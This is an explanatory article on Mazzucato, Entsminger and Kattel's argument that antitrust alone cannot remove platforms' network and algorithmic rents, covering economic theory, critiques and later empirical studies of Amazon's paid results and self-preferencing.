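# Mazzucato, Entsminger and Kattel on public value and the governance of digital platforms

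## The three texts and the ideas they start from

Digital platforms are services, such as Google's search engine, Amazon's marketplace and Facebook, that connect groups of people, such as buyers and sellers, and set the terms on which they interact. A few of the companies that run them grew so large in the 2010s that governments began to ask how the law should deal with them. Most of that debate has been about antitrust, the law against monopoly abuse, cartels and harmful mergers, which Europeans call competition law. In 2020 and 2021, Mariana Mazzucato, Josh Entsminger and Rainer Kattel, three researchers at University College London (UCL), argued that antitrust can help but is not enough on its own.

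Mazzucato, Entsminger and Kattel start from the idea that most of the harm a dominant platform does would continue if a government broke it up. *Reimagining the Platform Economy*, an essay the three wrote with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, argues that a break-up changes the number of companies but not how they make money. A set of "mini-Facebooks" would still collect data about users and sell advertisers the use of it, and competition might push each of them to collect more.

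### The authors and their texts

Mazzucato is an economist and the founding director of UCL's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose (IIPP). She became known for *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), in which she argued that governments took many of the early risks behind modern technology. Kattel is the institute's deputy director and a professor of innovation and public governance. Entsminger was a researcher there at the time, and in 2025 became a fellow of Harvard's Belfer Center, studying the American defence research agency DARPA and its imitators.

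Their argument exists in three versions. Mazzucato, Entsminger and Kattel (2020) first made it in a working paper, *Public Value and Platform Governance*. They asked how platforms create value and extract it, where extracting means taking income without a matching contribution to production. They named two kinds of income to look for, one that comes from being hard to avoid and one that comes from deciding what users see. The paper is 23 pages long and dated September 30, 2020, but it reached SSRN, an online archive of research papers, only on February 3, 2021. Two days later Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion essays to newspapers, published the essay with O'Reilly. The remaining version, "Reshaping platform-driven digital markets", opens *Regulating Big Tech*, a collection that Moore and Tambini (2021) edited for Oxford University Press. The e-book came out in 2021 and the printed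 book is dated 2022.

"Reshaping platform-driven digital markets" is a chapter in Moore and Tambini's *Regulating Big Tech*, published close in date to the working paper. Mazzucato's own list of publications puts it under book chapters and includes only one working paper on platforms by the three. The two texts are clearly closely related. The phrase "this chapter" remains in places in the working paper, and the publisher's summary of the whole book, as a library catalogue reproduces it for the printed edition, is almost identical to the working paper's abstract, including the words "this paper investigates". This looks like a clerical error, since the book's seventeen chapters also deal with disinformation, elections and media freedom. The chapter is at most eighteen pages long. The publisher made selected chapters of the book free to read, but there seems to be no free copy of this one,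 so it is unclear how far it differs from the working paper.

The Rockefeller Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme funded the working paper, while the essay lists no funders. The EU money came through BEYOND4.0, a project on how digital technology changes work, skills and welfare. The project had a budget of almost €3 million for 2019 to 2022, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The Omidyar Network is the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, so part of the funding for this critique of platforms came from a fortune made on one. Omidyar money also funded a later project on algorithmic rents, according to Mariana Mazzucato's *Digital* page.

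Mazzucato had already made much of the case in a 2019 essay on "digital feudalism" for Project Syndicate, and the working paper reuses some of its sentences. The essay's title compares platforms to lords who lived off land that other people worked. She wrote that platforms now gain from their hold on search and online shopping in the same way that seventeenth-century landowners gained from rising land prices and the robber barons from scarce oil. She acknowledged that Amazon had once given small publishers, including the publisher of her own first book, space they could not get in bookshops. But she complained that Amazon and Google had since begun to favour their own brands and to put firms that did not advertise with them at a disadvantage.

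The 2019 essay also makes a weaker version of the claim about break-ups. Mazzucato saw "no reason to assume" that many smaller Googles or Facebooks would behave differently. One obvious reason is that a small rival might win users by promising to collect less data about them. The 2021 essay at least gives a reason to expect the opposite. Advertisers are the paying customers, so companies that compete for them may race to extract more from users. Neither essay gives evidence about which pressure is stronger.

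### The setting in 2020

*What Polanyi Teaches Us about the Platform Economy and Structural Change* (2021) likens the platform's place in the digital era to the factory's in the industrial era. The pandemic had moved work, shopping and schooling online, and the largest platforms gained from it. Mazzucato and her co-authors (2021) reported that the combined stock market value of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft rose by $2.7 trillion in 2020. The Economics Observatory put Google's share of the global search market at nearly 87% in February 2021, with Microsoft's Bing under 7%. These figures are not evidence of extraction, because share prices also rise when interest rates fall, as they did that year, and a search engine can have 87% of the market because it works well.

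Governments were already moving to regulate platforms. In June 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice provisionally backed an order that limited how Facebook could combine data about its users. British experts were working on how to regulate the largest platforms, and Australia was preparing its own rules. In October a US House of Representatives committee concluded after a long investigation that the leading firms had amassed too much market power, and on December 15 the European Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. The working paper predates the House report and the European proposals. The essay came after them, and a month after Facebook and Twitter had banned a sitting American president, so its authors could treat regulation as a real possibility and argue about what it should aim to achieve.

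### Platforms, network effects and the consumer

A platform usually operates in a multi-sided market, which means it serves several groups and often charges one while serving another for free. Kaye, in *A platform for change*, retells a favourite example of economists, the bar that holds a ladies' night. Women drink free, men come because the women are there, and the men's spending pays for everything. Anyone who looked only at the women's drinks would conclude that the owner was losing money. Google has the same structure, since people search for free and advertisers pay to reach them. The price on one side of such a market is very weak evidence of whether the whole arrangement is fair.

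Platforms also tend to have network effects, meaning the service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone network with *n* subscribers allows *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs of people to talk, so ten subscribers make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950. The formula exaggerates the gain, since most people call only a few others, but a larger network is still more useful. A newcomer with a better telephone and no subscribers has almost nothing to sell. In 2019, Mazzucato used the example of telephone companies to argue that such businesses will predictably be large, and that the problem is how they use their position.

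Since the 1970s, American courts have mostly judged antitrust cases by the consumer welfare standard, under which conduct is unlawful when it harms consumers. In practice, the harm they look for is usually a higher price. If two airlines that fly the same route want to merge, the regulator asks whether fares will go up. Michalis, in a handbook chapter on competition law and the big platforms, argues that this reading prevailed from about the mid-1970s to the mid-2010s, weakened enforcement and in effect allowed today's giants to grow. A test that looks for high prices is hard to apply to a free service. Mazzucato and her co-authors go further in the 2021 essay, arguing that a platform could pay its users and still profit because the data they generate is so valuable to it. They want regulators to examine the other side of the market too, including how Amazon treats its sellers and how Uber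 treats its drivers.

Defenders of the standard think this misdescribes the law. *Monopoly Myths* (2020), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that writes on technology policy, argues that American statutes already cover harms other than price, such as threats to innovation, and that the early antitrust laws were meant to curb abuses and never prohibited size. ITIF worries that a campaign against platforms would cripple a useful business model and slow economic growth. ITIF is right about what the law says, but harms other than price are harder to prove. A regulator can easily record a fare increase, whereas a slightly worse search page or a product that no one launched leaves much less evidence.

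### Economic rent

The authors' alternative test asks whether a platform's income is rent. In economics, rent means more than what a tenant pays, but the idea began with farmland. Suppose the same labour and seed produce 100 sacks of wheat on a good field and 80 on the worst field that farmers still need to plough. The price of wheat has to cover the cost of farming the worst field, or nobody would farm it, so the good field yields a surplus of 20 sacks. Farmers compete for the good field until its owner receives the whole surplus. In this theory, which David Ricardo set out in 1817, the landlord has done nothing to produce the 20 sacks. The owner of the only car park near a stadium, who triples the charge on match days, is in a similar position.

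Later economists kept the word "rent" but dropped most of the disapproval. In modern textbooks, rent is any payment above the minimum needed to keep a resource in its present use. A footballer who earns £5 million a year but would keep playing for as little as £100,000 collects £4.9 million in rent. Mazzucato and her colleagues return to the older, more critical sense. In the 2021 essay, profit is the reward for taking risks that improve an economy's capacity to produce, while rent comes from taking an undue share of the reward without a comparable improvement.

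The definition depends on the word "undue". To apply it, someone has to measure a platform's contribution separately from its income, but much of mainstream economics holds that what people freely pay for a service is the best available measure of what it contributes. An old defence of high profits, associated with Joseph Schumpeter, also holds that the prospect of a temporary monopoly persuades firms to innovate. Treating all of the resulting profit as rent may therefore discourage innovation. The distinction is still useful, because the car park and the new invention are different cases and nobody can tell them apart from profit figures alone. But applying it to real cases requires a method that the general definition does not supply.

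Mazzucato, Entsminger and Kattel claim Adam Smith as a forerunner, and in 2019 Mazzucato wrote that Smith's ideal was a market free from rents, "not from the state". This is half right, because Smith did complain that landlords "love to reap where they never sowed". But he also spent a good part of *The Wealth of Nations* attacking monopolies and trade restrictions that states had created.

### Market failure, public value and market shaping

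The usual justification for government intervention in a market comes from market-failure theory. The theory starts from a theorem that if markets are competitive and complete, everyone is well informed and no transaction has side effects on third parties, then no reallocation of resources could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. It then lists the ways in which those conditions can fail. A factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing does not pay for the damage, so it produces too much smoke, and a tax on smoke corrects this. Monopoly is another failure, and antitrust is the standard remedy. In this theory, the state should withdraw once it has corrected the failure.

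Mazzucato objects that market failure theory limits the state to fixing markets. Katsonis's *Putting value creation back into public value* summarises a working paper in which Mazzucato and Josh Ryan-Collins argue that, in conventional economics, businesses create value and the public sector reacts. Mazzucato's usual counterexamples are the internet and GPS, both of which American taxpayers funded before any platform used them. A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that firms underinvest in basic research because they cannot keep all of its benefits, so public funding of the early internet is a standard example of correcting a market failure. But the theory does not settle which technologies to fund or for what purpose, and the idea of public value is meant to help answer those questions.

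The term "public value" has at least three meanings. Mark Moore, of Harvard, introduced it in *Creating Public Value* (1995) as a guide for public managers, who produce value for citizens much as company managers produce it for shareholders. His opening example is a town librarian who finds the library full of schoolchildren whose parents are still at work, and has to decide whether looking after them is a nuisance or a service the library should offer. Moore argues that a good manager looks for a course of action that is valuable, has political backing and is within the organisation's capacity.

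Barry Bozeman, in *Public Values and Public Interest* (2007), meant something closer to a moral agreement among citizens about the rights and benefits they should have, the obligations they owe one another, and the principles on which government should rest. Markets can fail by this measure even when they are efficient. A market in human kidneys might match buyers and sellers perfectly and still violate what most people believe about how the body and the poor should be treated.

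Mazzucato and Ryan-Collins see public value as something that public bodies, firms and civic groups create together. In *Getting serious about value*, Mazzucato and Kattel define it as "value that is created collectively for a public purpose". They add that citizens should help define the purpose and that the value should reach people fairly.

The choice between these meanings matters for a private search engine such as Google. Moore's version barely applies to Google itself, which is not a public agency, though it could guide the officials who regulate it. Bozeman's would concern whether the company respects rights that people already agree on, such as privacy. The collective version covers who contributed to the search engine, including taxpayers and users, what it is for, and who receives the gains. It takes in the most of the business but is also the hardest to apply, because people disagree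 about purposes and somebody has to decide between them. Mazzucato and Kattel have to rely on a procedure for finding a consensus, while Bozeman can appeal to one where it already exists.

Market shaping is the policy that follows from the collective version. The state uses its investment, purchasing, standards and rules to steer what a market produces, instead of waiting for the market to fail. For example, a city that announces it will buy only electric buses from next year shapes the bus market without correcting a defect in it. Mazzucato and her co-authors argue in the essay that every market already develops in some direction, and that advertising has set that direction for platforms, so a government that doesn't intervene accepts it.

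The familiar objection is that governments fail too. Officials may back the wrong technology or listen too closely to the companies they mean to steer, and they have more chances to do both when they shape markets than when they police them. Mazzucato, Entsminger and Kattel take part of this objection seriously. They want the state to rebuild its own expertise before it relies on consultants and advisers from Silicon Valley, and they see it as a bad sign for the state's independence that the big technology companies are driving the public sector's move to digital services.

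## The theoretical argument: why antitrust alone would leave the rents in place

### Three positions with the same aim

Mazzucato, Entsminger and Kattel's working paper identified three positions on what to do about the largest platforms. Elizabeth Warren, an American senator who ran for president in 2019, wanted to break them up. Her plan would have barred companies with global revenue of $25 billion or more a year from both running a marketplace and selling in it, and had regulators reverse mergers such as Facebook's purchase of Instagram. Tim O'Reilly, who soon afterwards co-wrote the 2021 essay, and Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, were among those who preferred other regulatory tools. Furman led an expert panel for the British government that recommended a code of conduct for the largest platforms and rules to help users take their data to a rival. Ryan Bourne of the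 Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, wanted governments to leave the platforms alone, arguing that commentators had once thought Myspace, Nokia and Kodak unbeatable too.

Mazzucato, Entsminger and Kattel object that everyone in this debate wants an efficient market and disagrees only about how to get one. Warren expected it to come from more rivals, Furman from better rules and Bourne from the next invention. On this view, nobody was asking what the market ought to produce or who should receive the gains. That is a little unfair, because Warren also worried about what platforms did to democracy, and O'Reilly had already complained about how platforms treat the firms that supply them, which is close to the authors' own concern. The objection applies better to the law than to these people, since a competition authority can act when rivalry has failed but usually has no mandate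 to ask what a market in advertising is for.

### What measures of power leave out

Competition authorities usually start by asking whether a company has market power, the ability to raise prices without losing too many customers. In a common test, they imagine a single seller raising its price by 5 or 10 per cent. If the increase would drive away enough buyers to be unprofitable, they conclude that the market is wider than that seller's products. They cannot apply this test in its usual form to a free search engine, because a 5 per cent increase on a price of zero is still zero.

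Mazzucato co-authored *Value creation and extraction in the platform economy* (Ryan-Collins, Dhondt and colleagues, 2022), a report for the EU project that had also funded the working paper. According to the report, users supply their data and attention for nothing, and the platform uses both to sell advertising and to improve its rankings, which then attract more users. So a platform can become more dominant without changing any price.

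Some critics have responded by widening the idea of market power into "platform power", which also covers social and political influence, such as the decision by Facebook and Twitter to ban a president. In the 2021 essay, Mazzucato and her co-authors ask for a clear definition of platform power and new ways to measure it, but they don't think a better measure would be enough. Even an exact measure of Amazon's power wouldn't show how much of its income comes from delivering parcels quickly and how much from charging sellers to be seen. They use the concept of rent to make that distinction.

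### Network rents and algorithmic rents

Mazzucato and colleagues divide platform rents into two kinds. One is network rents ("network monopoly rents" in the working paper's abstract), which a platform earns because network effects make the platform hard to avoid. For example, a hotel owner may reluctantly pay a booking site's commission because guests search for hotels there.

An algorithmic rent comes from the power to decide who sees what. Uber, one of the working paper's examples, uses software to choose which driver to offer each passenger and which passengers get a discount coupon, and neither drivers nor passengers can see the rule. Search engines and online shops have the same power when they rank results or products, as do companies that auction advertising space. In Google's search auction, an advertiser's position depends on its bid and on Google's estimate of the advertisement's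 quality, which the advertiser cannot recalculate.

Network and algorithmic rents often occur together, but they don't have to. A telephone company may be impossible to avoid, but it connects whatever number the caller dials, so it has a network rent and no algorithmic one. A small price-comparison site is easy to avoid, but it can still sell its top position if enough visitors never scroll down. The distinction matters for antitrust because more competition should reduce the income a platform gets from being unavoidable, while its effect on the income from ordering results is less obvious.

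Mazzucato, Entsminger and Kattel's preferred evidence on this point comes from Google's own founders. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students at Stanford, published a paper describing their search engine, with an appendix on advertising and "mixed motives". Their engine's top result for "cellular phone", for example, was a study of the danger of using a phone while driving. They wrote that a search engine taking money from phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They expected engines funded by advertising to favour advertisers over users, but Google began selling advertisements two years later.

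Brin and Page described a temptation, which is weaker evidence than a description of what their company later did. Ryan-Collins and colleagues describe when a platform is likely to give in to it. A young platform has to please users to grow, and the report credits the large platforms with real improvements in search, maps and communication. Once a platform is dominant, it gains more by competing with its own suppliers or charging them for visibility. The report cites estimates that Google's own content, rather than a link to another website, satisfies more than half of all Google searches. That figure is hard to interpret because someone who wants tomorrow's temperature is better off seeing it at once, even though a weather site loses a visitor.

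### Why a break-up might change little

The case against relying on break-ups rests on the second kind of rent, algorithmic rent, which a platform earns from its rule for ordering results and from the customers who pay to influence that rule. If a court splits the company and each successor keeps the same rule and paying customers, each also keeps a share of the rent. Mazzucato, Entsminger and Kattel warn that a break-up alone could make extraction "more diffuse" and help it pass as a normal feature of digital markets. They say the same about turning platforms into social infrastructure without changing the business model.

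Mazzucato, Entsminger and Kattel want to combine antitrust with policies on public purchasing, industry and regulation. They argue that governments will leave the job incomplete if they tackle only market power or only value extraction.

An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose products A and B sell at the same price, but A is worth 10 to every buyer and B is worth 8. B's seller pays the platform 1 per sale to list B first. Of 100 buyers, 60 take the first listing, while the other 40 compare them and choose A. The platform collects 60. The 60 buyers who took B each get 2 less in value than they would have from A, so together they lose 120, even though neither price has changed.

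Now suppose a court splits the platform into three, with 50, 30 and 20 buyers, and all three keep selling the top place.

| | Buyers | Take the first listing | Platform collects | Buyers lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 100 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Successor 1 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Successor 2 | 30 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Successor 3 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| All three successors | 100 | 60 | 60 | 120 |

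The buyers lose 120 because sixty of them own the worse product, and nobody gains that amount. The platform's 60 comes from B's seller, who pays it out of sales that A's seller would otherwise have made. A regulator who looked only at the platform's accounts would find the 60 and miss the buyers' loss, which is twice as large.

A's seller could try to buy the top place back. Suppose each seller makes 3 on a sale before paying any fee. In second place, A's seller still sells to the 40 people who compare and earns 120. In first place, A's seller would sell to all 100 but owe the fee on every sale, so moving up is worthwhile only if the fee is below 1.8. B's seller sells nothing in second place, so it would pay a fee of up to 3. With these numbers, the worse product wins the auction because its seller depends more on the buyers who don't compare.

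Competition among the three successors may or may not reduce the harm to buyers. Suppose they compete for sellers, who are the paying customers, and the fee falls from 1 to 0.5. The platforms' combined rent halves to 30, but the buyers still lose 120. This is the best case for the paper's claim, because it needs only the ordinary assumption that companies compete for their paying customers.

If the successors compete for buyers, the result can be the opposite. A buyer who takes B loses 2, so a platform that lists A first can win that buyer over if the time and trouble of switching are worth less than 2. If they are worth 1 and buyers notice the loss, the platforms that sell their top place will lose those customers, and the break-up alone will have solved the problem. If they are worth 5, because the buyer's saved details and favourite sellers are all on the old platform, the buyer stays.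 Noticing the loss is the harder condition to meet, because people who take the first listing don't compare, so they are the least likely to learn that A was better.

The example also shows how the two rents are connected. Network effects are a large part of why leaving a platform is hard, and the harder it is to leave, the further the platform can worsen its list before users who notice go elsewhere. A break-up that made leaving easy, perhaps by requiring the successors to carry one another's sellers, would therefore reduce algorithmic rents as well. So a split leaves the rents in place only under certain conditions. The example assumes that all three successors in the table keep the old rule, but whether real successors would is in dispute. Mazzucato, Entsminger and Kattel give a reason to expect that they would, but no evidence of how many users notice a worse list or how hard it is for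 them to leave.

### Do rents pay for innovation?

Bourne's case for leaving platforms alone draws on Joseph Schumpeter's defence of temporary monopoly. Baines and Hager (2024), in *Rentiership and intellectual monopoly in contemporary capitalism*, summarise Schumpeter's cycle. An innovator makes unusual profits, imitators catch up, profits fall back to normal and another innovator starts the cycle again. Schumpeter even defended some restrictions on competition, comparing them to the brakes that allow a motorist to drive faster. By this argument, Google's early profits rewarded a much better search engine, and a government that had confiscated them in 2004 would have discouraged whoever was working on the next one.

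Schumpeter's work supports the platforms less than this suggests. According to Baines and Hager, he mostly used the word "rent" for land. In the rare cases where he applied it to business, he meant the "unearned increment" that continues after the original breakthrough, and he said plainly that this was not a reward for performance. In Schumpeter's terms, then, a great deal depends on whether imitators can catch up, and network effects slow them down.

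Mazzucato and her co-authors reply to the objection in two ways. One is that the platforms are collecting rewards for risks that governments took first, as with the internet. This is a weak test for rent. Google's failed rivals used the same publicly funded internet, so public funding can't explain why Google earned so much more. The reply is a better argument for taxing successful companies than for calling a particular part of their income unearned.

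The other reply is that profit affects the direction of innovation, because the prospect of it encourages people to invent whatever earns it. If advertisers pay for attention, engineers will get better at capturing it, and the essay criticizes interfaces that foster addiction in order to collect more data. This answers Schumpeter's defenders, who tend to count how much innovation there is without asking what kind. But it doesn't show that less profit would produce better inventions, and advertising also paid for much of the improvement in search and maps that Ryan-Collins and colleagues praise.

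### Makers and takers

Other critics think Mazzucato, Entsminger and Kattel are too kind to ordinary business. In the *Introduction* to a journal issue on rentiership, the practice of living off rents, Birch and Ward (2023) describe a dispute among scholars who all oppose it. One group, which they loosely call Ricardian, sees rent itself as the problem, while Marxists see it as one more form of the exploitation of labour. Some Marxists object to dividing the economy into "makers" and "takers" (Birch and Ward cite Mazzucato as an example) because it implies that there is a good, productive capitalism underneath the bad one.

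Brett Christophers, a geographer, takes the point furthest. Baines and Hager report his argument that if labour is the only source of value, all profit is unearned, so rent is nothing special. Birch and Ward's worry is more political. They fear that rent will become a morality tale in which blaming a few greedy companies excuses the faults of the whole system, and they think the word's new popularity with the *Financial Times* and the World Economic Forum makes this more likely.

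The objection is partly right, as Uber shows. If Uber published its matching rule and every driver agreed that it was fair, the algorithmic rent might disappear, but drivers could still be badly paid because there are many of them and they need the work. Nothing would be wrong according to a theory based on distorted matching. But one can object to misleading search results without a theory of all profit, and someone who thinks that all profit is unearned has no particular reason to fix those results first.

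The argument is weakest where it classifies whole companies. The essay criticizes only firms whose "primary business" is extraction, not Apple, Google or Amazon as such. This division fits Google badly, since Google plainly both creates value and extracts it. The working paper's two rents avoid this problem because they describe streams of income within a company. Amazon can earn a legitimate fee for storing a seller's goods and also a rent for hiding a better product on page three of its search results.

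Free-market economists use "rent" in a sense that implies the opposite remedy. Birch and Ward recall that Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger, who shaped the modern idea of "rent-seeking" from the late 1960s, meant the gains people make by lobbying governments for favours. On that view, a state that steers markets creates more rents to seek.

### The missing benchmark

To call part of a platform's income rent, someone has to say what the income would have been otherwise. This was easy in the invented example, which fixed the value of A at 10. But one real buyer wants the cheapest kettle and another wants a kettle tomorrow, so any order will suit some buyers better than others. The working paper itself expresses doubt that a neutral way to rank or match exists, and it does not measure any rents. Its definition of rent therefore lacks an agreed baseline.

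The difficulty of measuring rent predates platforms. Ricardo could measure the rent of a good field against the worst field in use because his theory assumed that the worst field had no better use. Baines and Hager explain that this method fails for capital because money invested in a search engine could earn nearly as much in some other business, so the textbook measure counts only the small difference as rent. If the other business also has a monopoly, the comparison misses the rent in both. They quote the economist Beth Stratford, who concludes that "there is no practical way to distinguish the rent component within any given income".

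Stratford (2020), in *The Threat of Rent Extraction in a Resource-constrained Future*, uses fair compensation for the recipient's labour as the benchmark. Any reward above it is rent if it depends on assets others cannot quickly copy. For platforms this definition is clear but drastic. A shareholder who has never worked at Google contributes no labour, so every dividend that depends on Google's hard-to-copy assets is rent, including whatever part of it persuaded people to risk their money.

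Mazzucato and other colleagues made a fuller attempt in a 2020 working paper and then in a journal article, *Mapping modern economic rents* (Mazzucato, Ryan-Collins and Gouzoulis, 2023). The article aims to separate "good" rents, which are key to innovation and growth, from "bad" rents, which contribute to stagnation and inequality. The 2020 version, as Ryan-Collins and colleagues quote it, defines rent as income from a scarce asset, or from control of a necessary activity, above the cost of maintaining it.

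That is more precise than the essay's "undue share", but the size of the rent still depends heavily on what counts as maintenance. An imaginary platform with an income of 100 might spend 40 on servers and staff and 25 on research, and its investors might have needed a return of at least 15 to take the risk. If only servers and staff count as maintenance, the rent is 60. It falls to 35 if research also counts, and to 20 if the investors' return does too. The choice makes a large difference for real platforms, because Ryan-Collins and colleagues report that the biggest account for almost a quarter of all research and development spending by America's listed non-financial companies.

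Sorting rents by their effects doesn't remove the problem. The effects may take years to appear, and the same advertising income can pay for both a better map and a more addictive feed. Mazzucato and colleagues describe the article as taking "some first steps", and it ends by proposing a research and policy agenda. It draws the distinction that the argument about platforms depends on but doesn't provide the missing benchmark. A year later, Baines and Hager, who cite the article, still knew of few if any attempts to measure rent from companies' accounts.

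Baines and Hager propose watching for a change in how companies behave instead of looking for a fixed quantity of rent. They say a company "rentierizes" when its profit margin rises and it pays more to shareholders relative to what it invests in buildings and equipment. If margins rise but the company invests more and pays out relatively less, they call it expansion. They applied this to American non-financial companies from 1950 to 2019 and found that rentierization had become more prominent since the 2000s. The measure has the advantage that anyone can calculate it from published accounts. But it can't detect an algorithmic rent, because a platform that sold its top listings to the worst products and spent the money on data centres would count as expanding.

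The sociologist Andrew Sayer thinks critics make too much of the lack of a clear line between earned and unearned income. In *Rentiership, 'improperty' and moral economy* (2020), he defends the distinction. He argues, in a passage that Baines and Hager quote, that unclear cases do not abolish the clear ones, and that the worst forms of rent should concern us most. Baines and Hager answer that a concept which works only for extreme cases can't describe capitalism as a whole. That is a serious problem for a theory of capitalism but a much smaller one for a regulator, who has to judge one platform's list at a time. The regulator can ask what the same platform would have put first if nobody had paid, which is roughly the comparison behind the authors' later and narrower idea of attention rents.

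## What later studies measured

### Attention rents

The 2020 working paper defined algorithmic rent so broadly that almost any ranking might produce some. O'Reilly, Mazzucato and the economist Ilan Strauss narrowed the idea in "Algorithmic attention rents", a 2024 journal article about platforms that earn most of their money from advertising. An attention rent is what a platform gains by steering users' attention to worse results that it is paid to show. According to Cambridge Core's *Algorithmic Rents* (2024), the notice of a public discussion of the article, the theory is that platforms extract more as they grow because they control the attention of so many people.

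To find such a rent, the group compares paid results with organic ones, which a platform ranks without payment. Strauss (2024), in the conference slides *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?*, treats the organic ranking as the constant against which sellers compete. Suppose a search for "kettle" shows a paid kettle above one that ranks higher in the organic results, and the paid kettle is more expensive or less relevant. That is evidence of steering, but for there to be a rent, shoppers would also have to choose the paid kettle because of its position, and Amazon would have to earn more than it would from the organic ranking.

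Anyone can look up the organic (unpaid) results, which is a big improvement on 2020, but the platform also controls that ranking. Amazon ranks products partly by past sales and reviews, so a good new kettle may start on page four, and an advertisement that moves it to the top could help shoppers. A platform could also let its organic results get worse, which would reduce the measured steering.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) instead judge a ranking by its results. They call it biased if a different order could have made buyers or sellers better off without making the other group worse off. This definition is better, but applying it requires data on how much each product sells at each position, which platforms rarely share.

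### Amazon's paid results

Mazzucato co-wrote two studies that apply the idea to Amazon. In *Behind the clicks*, Rock, Strauss and colleagues (2024) examined the three most-clicked products in each of more than 2,000 searches on Amazon's marketplace. Among these products, advertisements were on average 17% more expensive than organic results and a third less relevant to the search. The team then estimated how price, quality and place on the screen affected clicks, and found that place mattered a great deal. Shoppers paid less attention to price and relevance among the five most prominent results, four of which were typically advertisements.

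In an earlier working-paper version, Rock, Strauss and colleagues (2023) made the stronger claim that neither a higher price nor lower relevance significantly changed shoppers' choices among the top five. The difference matters because a platform can sell the top place to anyone if its shoppers ignore price, but it loses some sales if they respond even weakly.

The group attributes this to "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on the first option that is good enough. Strauss, O’Reilly and Mazzucato (2024) build a legal argument on this in *Amazon’s Algorithmic Rents*. They argue that shoppers may keep clicking inferior advertisements because they depend on the list to learn what is for sale. This challenges a common assumption in antitrust doctrine that competition is "just a click away", so a shop with a worse list soon loses its customers. When shoppers keep clicking,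 Amazon can charge sellers for visibility they used to earn. By the time of the article, it had a $37.7 billion advertising business.

Yu (2024), an economist outside the group, found much the same price gap in *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*. Yu recorded Amazon's results for several thousand popular search terms, six times a day for two months in 2022. The top advertised products cost 16% more than their organic counterparts. Because a higher price may reflect better quality, Yu also used sales to estimate how much shoppers valued each product. Shoppers got less value on average from advertised products than from organic ones in similar positions. Two separate sets of data therefore give decent support to the claim that paid results tend to be worse.

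The claim about cause is harder to establish from clicks. Amazon puts some products near the top because it expects people to want them, and those products would get many clicks even if position had no effect. The 17% figure also covers only products that had already drawn many clicks, so it leaves out the advertisements that shoppers ignored. Clicks do not show whether shoppers bought the product, and neither rankings nor clicks show what a seller paid for its place or how much of the payment Amazon kept as profit. Strauss asks in the slides whether the harms they describe have anything to do with market power, and leaves the question open.

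### Company accounts and research papers

Profits appear in company accounts, which Ryan-Collins and colleagues examined in 2022 for the EU-funded project BEYOND4.0. They compared American platforms with European ones and concluded that the American firms "may be extracting more value than they are creating".

On the financial side, they compared Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Facebook and Microsoft with Spotify, Trivago, Yandex, SAP and Booking Holdings. The comparison between continents is imprecise, because Booking Holdings, which they describe as Dutch, has its headquarters in Connecticut. They looked for "financialisation", a shift from long-term investment towards raising the share price, and found some. Apple, Google and Facebook had begun regular share buy-backs by about 2014, and Apple returned almost $100 billion to shareholders in 2021.

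But the same companies also spent heavily on research, data centres and warehouses. Amazon paid no dividend and made its first major buy-backs only in 2022. A company's age seems to explain its payouts better than its nationality does. One of the report's tables also lists Apple's total buy-backs up to 2021 as $2.9 billion, which is clearly wrong. Apple spent more than that in 2021 alone, when buy-backs made up most of what it returned to shareholders.

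The other half of the study covers 5,332 scientific papers that employees of Google, Amazon, Facebook or five European platforms wrote with European researchers. A platform employee was the first author of 3% of Amazon's papers, 12% of Google's, 25% of Facebook's and 39% of the European platforms'. Ryan-Collins and colleagues interpret a low share as a sign of extraction, because the company learns from work that other people lead. But they note that papers led by a platform have fewer authors, and suggest that the platform may be keeping the details to itself. First authorship can't test the claim of extraction if high and low shares both count against a company. Other researchers can also learn from a published paper, regardless of who its first author is.

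The researchers could identify a funder for only 30% to 50% of the papers. For Facebook, they found funders for 306 of 817. National science foundations came first in 152 of these and European bodies in 74, and the researchers conclude that Facebook pays for little of the research it takes part in. But they suspect that the platforms funded most of the papers that list no funder. If so, Facebook may have paid for most of the remaining 511.

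Amazon appears the most extractive in the authorship figures, but it also had the highest share of papers linked to start-ups and other young companies: 5%, against 2% for the European platforms. Ryan-Collins and colleagues call the overall benefits to Europe "mixed", and their figures support that much better than the claim about extraction. They don't add up the value created or the value extracted, so they can't say which is larger.

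### Amazon's own brands

Researchers outside the group have mostly studied self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products over those of other sellers. Amazon, for example, sells Amazon Basics batteries alongside Duracell's. When a platform gives its own product a better position, it gains from the sale rather than from an outside seller's payment for the position. But researchers again have to decide what position a product deserved.

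Three studies have tried to measure self-preferencing on Amazon, with conflicting results. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, recorded what 184 American shoppers saw in 3,019 of their own searches. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, ran 100 common searches every week on 22 national Amazon sites. Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, measured how visible each product was in organic search on Amazon's German, French and British sites.

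| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Farronato and colleagues | Amazon brands with products of similar price, rating, delivery and relevance | Amazon brands 3.8 positions higher |
| Waldfogel | Amazon brands with products of similar price, rating and delivery status | Amazon brands 24 positions higher |
| Jürgensmeier and Skiera | The same product when Amazon or another firm was the default seller | No significant difference in seven of eight samples; Amazon 4.9% more visible in the other |
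| Jürgensmeier and Skiera | Amazon Basics with close substitutes from other sellers | Amazon Basics 46% to 50% less visible |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which product features each team controlled for. In the study of American shoppers, Amazon's brands had an advantage of 6.2 positions, which shrank to 3.8 once the researchers controlled for features such as low prices and good reviews. Features they couldn't observe might explain more of it. Waldfogel controlled for only a few features and found by far the largest advantage, which he is careful to call a "rank differential" and not a bias.

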